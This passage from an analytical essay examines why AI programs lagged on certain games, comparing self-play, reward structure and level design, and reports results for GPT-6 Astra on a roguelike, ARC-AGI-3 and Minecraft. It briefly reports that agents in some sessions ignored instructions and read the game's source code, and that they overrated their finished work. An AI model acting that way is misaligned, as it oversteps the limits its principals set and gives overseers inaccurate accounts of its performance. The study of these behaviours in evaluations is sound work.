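One of the games is a roguelike, like NetHack, with dungeons that change from game to game. Its author never published it, so no model can have read a walkthrough. Each program played 80 unseen seeds. The other games include StarCraft II and Freeciv, an open-source version of Civilization in which the program had to conquer its opponents. The table gives the average success rates.

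| Model that wrote the program | Unpublished roguelike | StarCraft II, Elite opponent | StarCraft II, strongest cheating opponent | Civilization, one normal opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0% | 0% | No figure | No figure |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.8% | 59% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6% | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 92% | 69% | 100% |

Astra's programs cleared 470 of 480 roguelike games over six sessions. Each session took about an hour or less and cost $14.85 on average at list prices, while Fable 5's sessions took 1.5 to 7.5 hours and cost $72.80 on average. For the two larger games, Astra had only three sessions per condition, and the results varied. Against the strongest StarCraft opponent, which receives unfair advantages, its three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games.

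The agents' existing knowledge wasn't enough to write a strong program. When they had to write one in a single attempt, without playing the game, even the best model averaged no more than 27% on the roguelike. Playing and revising added between 10 and 78 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents learned by trial and error, but stored what they learned as code instead of in the settings of a neural network.

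Huang and Xiao describe one such correction in a Civilization session. Five newly built settlers had disappeared, and the agent assumed that enemies were killing them. It twice added escorts, which didn't help. It then read in the game's log that the city had disbanded the settlers because it couldn't feed them. The agent changed its rule to require a surplus of food, replayed the same game and confirmed that a new settler survived. The finished program still won only 2 of its 16 test games.

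The agents were also poor judges of their finished work. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that an agent ended by itself, its last check included only seeds it had already used. Agents that predicted their final success rate were usually too optimistic. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents fresh test seeds partway through, and the finished programs did 12.4 points better on average. The researchers started twelve comparisons and completed nine, all of which showed an improvement. An agent's claim to have mastered a game is therefore weak evidence, which makes the server's log of the NetHack win more valuable.

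In 30 of 292 sessions, agents ignored instructions and read the roguelike's source code, which was in a compressed form that is awkward for people to read. These agents did no better in the tests, which hints that Astra's access to NetHack's source may have mattered less than it seems. However, NetHack has far more rules to discover than the roguelike, where a game takes seconds and an agent can keep trying after thousands of deaths.

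The other results have limits too. In StarCraft and Civilization, the opponents were the games' built-in programs, which are much weaker than the professionals AlphaStar faced. The roguelike is useful as evidence because it is unfamiliar, but it is a single file of code, and clearing it requires much less than winning NetHack.

### What had been missing

The case that NetHack agents had lacked written knowledge is quite strong. Symbolic bots won the 2021 contest with rules from the wiki and the source code. Human-written skills later nearly tripled the progress of 14 language models, and Astra then won the game with the source code and a set of helper programs. On this reading, Astra succeeded because it combined a neural network with the kind of knowledge that AutoAscend's programmers had.

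However, language models had known most of these facts for years. Kenny notes that a model can explain a monster or a resistance and then ignore it in play, because "knowing what to do and actually doing it are very different things." Fox and colleagues also assume that their agents already know the game's conventions. If knowing the facts were enough, earlier models should have done much better than 1% or 2%.

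They lacked a way to apply the facts at the right moment, thousands of times in a row. A written rule does this automatically, and so does a program that searches a complete log. This suggests a narrower version of the explanation from 2021, in which symbolic bots were ahead because their knowledge was already in a form that controlled their play. An agent that has read the wiki page about floating eyes can still hit one, unless a line of code prevents it.

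The other reading gives more credit to the model. People wrote AutoAscend's rules and the 78 skills, but Astra wrote its own harness. In Kenny's experience, weaker models failed with a harness built by hand, and Astra succeeded with the one it wrote. Both the model and the harness changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. Gauntlet is more convincing, because all the models played the same roguelike and started with the same empty file, and their success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, to 97.9% for Astra.

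Astra may have seen the code of BotHack and AutoAscend in training, since both are public, so its harness might owe a good deal to human programmers. This is a reasonable worry about NetHack, but exposure to that code can't explain Astra's performance on the unpublished roguelike, and it can't easily explain its performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with undisclosed rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model worked out how those games behave and wrote this down as compact logical rules.

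The evidence favours the second reading, and most of the support comes from Gauntlet. A general model can now write and correct the kind of code that gave symbolic bots their lead, at least for games of moderate size. The NetHack win is consistent with this and extends it to a much longer game, but one open-book win with the easiest kind of character doesn't show how much the model, the source code and the helpers each contributed. It also doesn't show that the ability carries over to every long game. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that the same model lost its equipment in Minecraft and never recovered.

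A fairer test would alter some of NetHack's rules, for example by making floating eyes safe to hit and some familiar food poisonous, and withhold the new source code. An agent that relied on remembered facts would do worse, while one that could discover rules and turn them into code should recover after a few deaths. Having the agent play all 13 roles many times would also give a win rate, which three games as a Valkyrie can't provide.

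The win gives only limited support to the explanation that too few people had tried. Kenny is one blogger, and no laboratory is publicly known to have set out to win NetHack with Astra. OpenAI had spent enormous sums on the model, but for general purposes. But the explanation would predict a win using methods that already existed in 2021, and this win came from a new model, after three attempts. Antithesis, whose staff had been working on the game since 2020, needed about six years to find wins reliably, even though its search could try each dungeon repeatedly.

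## What the games share, tested against games that fell early

AI progress on Angry Birds, Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack may have lagged predictions for the same reason. If so, the three games must share a feature that slows programs down, and games that machines mastered early should lack it. Go, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2 make a good comparison.

AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol in March 2016, according to Scientific American. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, according to Google DeepMind (2017). In 2019, Pluribus beat professionals at poker, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 with a reduced set of characters, and AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II but did not show that it could regularly beat the very best players.

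### Seven games compared

The table lists features that might explain slow progress. It gives computing budgets in processor-hours, which are only roughly comparable because the chips differ. The poker entries follow from the rules of the game.

| Game | Fast, exact simulator | Self-play | Frequent reward | New levels each time | Decisions in a game | Knowledge people bring | Best-funded attempt (processor-hours) | Main sources |
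|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | No; a fast imitation by 2021 | Not in the usual contest | Yes, within a few shots | Yes | A few shots per level | Everyday physics | No figure; university teams | Renz; Stephenson and colleagues; Xue and colleagues |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | No | No | No | About 900 a minute | What keys and ladders are for | No figure; leading laboratories | Ecoffet and colleagues; Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues |
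| NetHack | Yes, since 2020 | No | Points yes, winning no | Yes | Hundreds of thousands for a win | Written guides | About 2,700 (2021) | Hambro and colleagues |
| Go | Yes | Yes | No, only the result | No | A couple of hundred | Little beyond the rules | About 172,000 | Silver and colleagues |
| Poker | Yes | Yes | After each hand | New cards each hand | A few per hand | Little beyond the rules | No figure | Rules of the game |
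| StarCraft II | The game itself, in many copies | Yes | Mainly the result | No, known maps | 1% to 10% of NetHack's | Records of human games | About 405,000 | Vinyals and colleagues; *Dungeons and Data* |
| Dota 2 | No; many copies at half speed | Yes | Yes, with added rewards | No | About 20,000 | Rules for buying items | Up to 6.6 million | Berner and colleagues; OpenAI |

Only the self-play column separates the games that held out from the games that fell. Every other feature has at least one counterexample.

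### Features that fail the comparison

The lack of an exact simulator hurt the Angry Birds programs, but agents for Montezuma's Revenge could run the real game at high speed and most still scored little. OpenAI won at Dota 2 without a fast version of the game.

Rare rewards explain much of the trouble with Montezuma's Revenge. But rewards are also rare in Go, where Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero program received nothing until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Angry Birds shows the result of a shot within seconds, yet people kept beating AI programs at it.

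The need to handle new situations doesn't separate the games that lagged from those that fell early. New levels were hard for neural agents in Angry Birds and NetHack, but Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every game. Poker fell early even though players get new cards in every hand.

Length explains slow progress well only for NetHack. An Angry Birds level takes a few shots, while StarCraft II and Dota 2 require thousands of decisions. Hidden information doesn't explain it either. StarCraft players can't see most of what their opponents are building, and poker players can't see each other's cards, but programs learned to cope with both.

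Small budgets may have delayed progress on Angry Birds and NetHack, but DeepMind, OpenAI and Uber all worked on Montezuma's Revenge. AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence that a small budget is enough to master Go. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that the program had only four processing units and played 4.9 million training games in three days. But Silver and colleagues describe a machine with four TPUs as what it used in matches, so its training probably took much more hardware.

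The need for outside knowledge is harder to rule out as a cause, because people use some in all three games where progress lagged. But Dota 2 players also learn a great deal from guides, and OpenAI Five acquired its skill mostly through play. Missing knowledge therefore delays a learning program mainly when the program can't learn it through practice, and how much it learns from practice depends partly on its opponent.

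### How an equal opponent teaches a beginner

Silver and colleagues describe how AlphaZero learned by playing itself, in roughly these steps:

1. A neural network receives the board position. It gives each possible move a probability p and estimates the result v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search explores many continuations from that position. It favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as likely and that have led to good positions. The share of the search spent on each move becomes an improved probability, π.
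3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings. Reducing the squared difference makes the estimates of the result more accurate, and reducing the sum makes the network's move probabilities more like those of the search.
5. The adjusted network plays both sides of the next games.

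Two beginners at Go play badly, but one of them still wins, so even the first games of self-play contain some information about which positions are good. Because the network plays against itself, its opponent improves as it does and punishes subtler mistakes. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. The finished program won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

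Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, call this a "perfect curriculum", because an opponent of similar strength provides the right level of difficulty for any agent, weak or strong. A formula in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) makes the idea more precise. One way to choose training opponents is to favour those with a high value of

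x(1 − x),

where x is the agent's chance of winning. This is also the variance of the result, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. It peaks at 0.25 for an even match. For a player who succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it is about 0.001, or 250 times lower. A beginner at Montezuma's Revenge is in that position, since nearly every attempt ends with the same score of zero.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) gives some support to the argument, using a card game in which players can't see one another's hands. An agent that trained against its current self won 43.5% of its games against the toughest of three scripted opponents, and one that trained against its own earlier versions won 40.6%. That gap is small, but agents that trained only against the scripted opponent did worse against it than the agent that trained against its current self. This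 suggests that training only against a strong player is a poor way to learn.

### Where self-play falls short

Self-play sometimes cycles through the same strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent that has learned to play rock soon meets a copy that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, which rock beats again. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes this as a general weakness, because agents may forget how to beat their own earlier strategies.

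In StarCraft II, self-play alone wasn't enough to produce a strong agent, according to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020). DeepMind trained AlphaStar with a league of agents that used different strategies, including some trained to exploit the main agent's weaknesses. Because AlphaStar needed this league as well as human games, its success is weaker evidence for simple self-play than AlphaZero's.

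An equal opponent is also useless if neither player can do anything that affects the result. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to take penalty kicks against a goalkeeper. A kicker that can't walk never reaches the ball, so it would hardly ever have scored by chance. For the first 10–15% of training, the researchers therefore also rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving forward. The reward at step t was

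αₜ × (reward for basic skills) + (1 − αₜ) × (reward for winning, at the end only),

and α fell gradually to zero. Montezuma's Revenge would need similar help even as a two-player game. If two untrained agents raced for the first key, both would usually die on the way.

Self-play can only help programs that learn, and the best Angry Birds and NetHack programs of their day were symbolic bots. The lack of self-play may explain why no neural agent overtook those bots the way AlphaStar overtook the handwritten StarCraft bots, but it can't explain why the bots themselves fell short of people. Handwritten knowledge and fast search were enough in chess, where Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, long before AlphaZero learned the game through self-play (Silver et al.).

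### Single-player games that fell quickly

The lack of an opponent is not enough to delay progress, since AI did well at many single-player games early. By 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network had passed the human testers on many Atari games, including Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Most Atari games have no opponent that learns.

A beginner can make progress in Breakout without an improving opponent. A paddle that moves at random will sometimes hit the ball, and every broken brick scores. An agent that returns the ball slightly more often breaks slightly more bricks. The game's points therefore let an agent learn gradually, as an improving opponent does in Go.

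A later DeepMind program, MuZero, is a cleaner test because it used one general method for both kinds of game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and 741,813 on Alien, where the human benchmark was 7,128. MuZero could not play against itself in either Atari game, but in Alien, a maze game, the player can collect points almost immediately.

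So the self-play explanation needs to be more general. Progress seems to depend on whether a beginner can sometimes succeed and whether slightly better play brings slightly better results. An opponent of equal strength is one way to provide this and well-spaced points are another, but Montezuma's Revenge has neither.

NetHack fits the pattern less well. Beginners earn points from the start, which gives an agent something to learn from, but it can keep raising its score without getting closer to a win. Angry Birds hardly fits at all, because easy levels come before harder ones and the player soon sees whether a shot worked. Neural agents in the contest had enough feedback but too little practice.

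A faster simulator would help with Angry Birds but not with Montezuma's Revenge. Saying that AI systems lacked enough useful practice in all three games obscures this difference, and it is too broad to explain much because almost any failure to learn fits that description.

### Replacing the missing opponent

Researchers have tried to recreate the benefits of self-play in single-player tasks. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) let an agent compete with its own past results, rewarding it according to whether a new score passes a threshold based on its recent scores. With the threshold at the median, about half of the games would count as wins, however weak or strong the agent was.

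This could help in NetHack, where scores vary, but it would not help a beginner at Montezuma's Revenge, whose scores would all be zero and so could not be ranked.

*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of related methods, calls competing with past scores "self-competition" and distinguishes two effects of self-play. The opponent sets the standard for the reward, and its moves create new situations for the agent to face. Self-competition has only the first effect, so a NetHack agent would still meet the same dangerous dungeons, however generously its results were ranked.

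Another approach adds a second agent to set goals for the first. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) notes that competition between agents can create a series of lessons automatically, but is hard to apply to tasks that don't naturally take the form of a two-player game. In the paper's review of earlier work, a method that generated suitable goals without competition did better. A gradual series of lessons may therefore matter more than an opponent.

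### ARC-AGI-3

Explanations that fit a few old games should also work on other games. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a useful test because its designers built new single-player games that programs couldn't already know.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and acts by pressing a few keys or clicking squares. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as a picture of a key, but they do assume a basic understanding of objects, gravity and things that pursue goals. Each game starts with a deliberately easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

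ARC-AGI-3's designers generally required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed lucky wins on the opening levels. Rewards are therefore rare. The levels are also unfamiliar and there is no opponent, but the benchmark offers a gradual series of lessons.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human takes h actions on a level and the program takes a, the level score is basically

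(h / a)².

A program that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A player who matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 6.7%. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, but the Standard score is the fairer comparison with the March result. In a run with the second harness at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

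These results suggest that games without an opponent are not hard for every kind of program. The games had no opponent in either March or September, so the change in results must have come from the models and their harnesses. An agent that starts with random settings may need millions of attempts and a reward for each small improvement, but Astra could infer a rule from a few observations, write it down and use it on the next level.

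The easy opening levels didn't help the earlier models much, so a gradual increase in difficulty isn't always enough. Handmade help was also unreliable. A harness that researchers built raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

The private games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could still train it on large numbers of similar puzzles. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 suspect that something like this happened with their two earlier benchmarks, and no public evidence settles whether it happened here. The designers also kept only games that at least two of ten human testers could finish. Choosing games that are easy for people tends to make programs look slow, so the low scores in March are weak evidence about single-player games in general.

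### GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft

Most of the ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only a few minutes. Minecraft, a much longer single-player game, tests the same model. The player gathers materials and builds tools in a world generated by an algorithm, and can eventually fight a final boss, the Ender Dragon.

In September 2026, the testing company Vals AI let GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours and streamed the game live. The model played through the computer's ordinary interface, according to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026). It got further than any earlier AI system but never reached the dragon.

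A player needs eyes of ender, made from blaze rods and ender pearls, to open the portal to the final boss. Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026) reports that Astra built a partly automatic farm for blaze rods and collected six, along with three pearls. Under the game's standard rules, six rods are enough for twelve eyes, but each eye also needs a pearl, so Astra could make only three. The portal can require up to twelve, so Astra was probably well short of the final fight.

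Astra then put its most valuable items in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed where Astra would reappear after dying. A player can gather the materials again, so Tom's Hardware's comparison of the loss to a complete reset of the game is a little strong, but Astra spent most of the following hours growing potatoes.

Some viewers described the model as defeated or sad, but Infobae points out that such behaviour doesn't show that it felt anything. A note Astra wrote after the explosion is a more useful clue. It was a reminder to carry important items "with keepInventory", a Minecraft setting that lets players keep their belongings when they die. If the setting was on, as the note suggests, the items would have been safer in Astra's inventory than in the chest. Astra seems to have had this information but not used it in time.

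Astra's failure in Minecraft fits the self-play explanation only superficially. The game has no opponent of matching skill, but Astra wasn't learning it from scratch and made a lot of progress without such an opponent. One serious mistake and a poor recovery then stopped it.

The length of the game doesn't fully explain the failure either, since Astra won NetHack, another long game, in the same month. But it received NetHack's screen as text, while in Minecraft it had to interpret pictures. Its Minecraft notes include a reminder that a tall green object was sugar cane, not a creeper.

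The same model did well in another three-dimensional game under easier conditions. Notebookcheck reports that Astra finished Portal, a single-player puzzle game, in about 3,300 tool calls. The game paused while the model computed its next action, and about 24 hours of play were edited into a two-hour video. Portal has the same puzzles every time, introduces its ideas gradually and lets players retry after a mistake, and many solutions are available online. The win doesn't show which of these advantages mattered.

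Minecraft itself didn't stay unfinished for long. The Gemini 4 Argon agents finished it in October, though they worked as a team of four. Each system had one run, under different conditions, so nobody can say whether the model, the number of agents or the harness made the difference.

### What a sample of three can establish

The table covers few games, but it can still rule out simple rules, because that takes only one clear counterexample. AI progress on Montezuma's Revenge was slow even though its levels don't change, so changing levels are not necessary for a delay. A reward at the very end doesn't always cause a delay either, since Go has one and progress on Go wasn't delayed.

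It is much worse at showing that a feature causes delay. There are 35 ways to pick three games out of seven. If the three late games had been picked at random, the chance that they would be exactly the three without an opponent is 1/35, or about 3%. That sounds impressive, but self-play was one of eight candidates. If each of the eight also split the games into a group of three and a group of four, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is

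1 − (34/35)⁸ ≈ 21%.

How the games were chosen is a bigger problem. Angry Birds, Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack are in the table because AI progress on them was slow. The other four are famous because programs beat human champions, and games with human champions usually have two or more players. The table was therefore likely to show a link between self-play and early success whether or not self-play was the cause. Adding Breakout as an eighth row would break the perfect match between the two.

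To measure how much a feature matters, researchers would need to choose games before knowing which were late. Suppose that 30 of 100 single-player games and 10 of 100 two-player games were late. Single-player games would then be three times as likely to be late, even though most of them weren't. Researchers can't estimate either rate from three late games, because that sample leaves out all the games that fell on time.

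Experiments within one game avoid much of this problem. When Burda and colleagues added their novelty bonus, scores rose although the game stayed the same. That result is better evidence about rare rewards than any comparison between Montezuma's Revenge and Go.

Researchers could test self-play in a similar way in Angry Birds. In 2015, Renz proposed a version in which two agents take alternate shots at the same level. Each first makes a secret bid for the right to start, and whoever makes the winning shot gets all the points. If the higher bidder wins, it gives its bid to the other agent. Researchers could train one agent by self-play on this version and another on the ordinary game, with the same number of shots, then test both alone on new levels. If the self-play agent did clearly better, the lack of an opponent would be a much more plausible cause of part of the delay.
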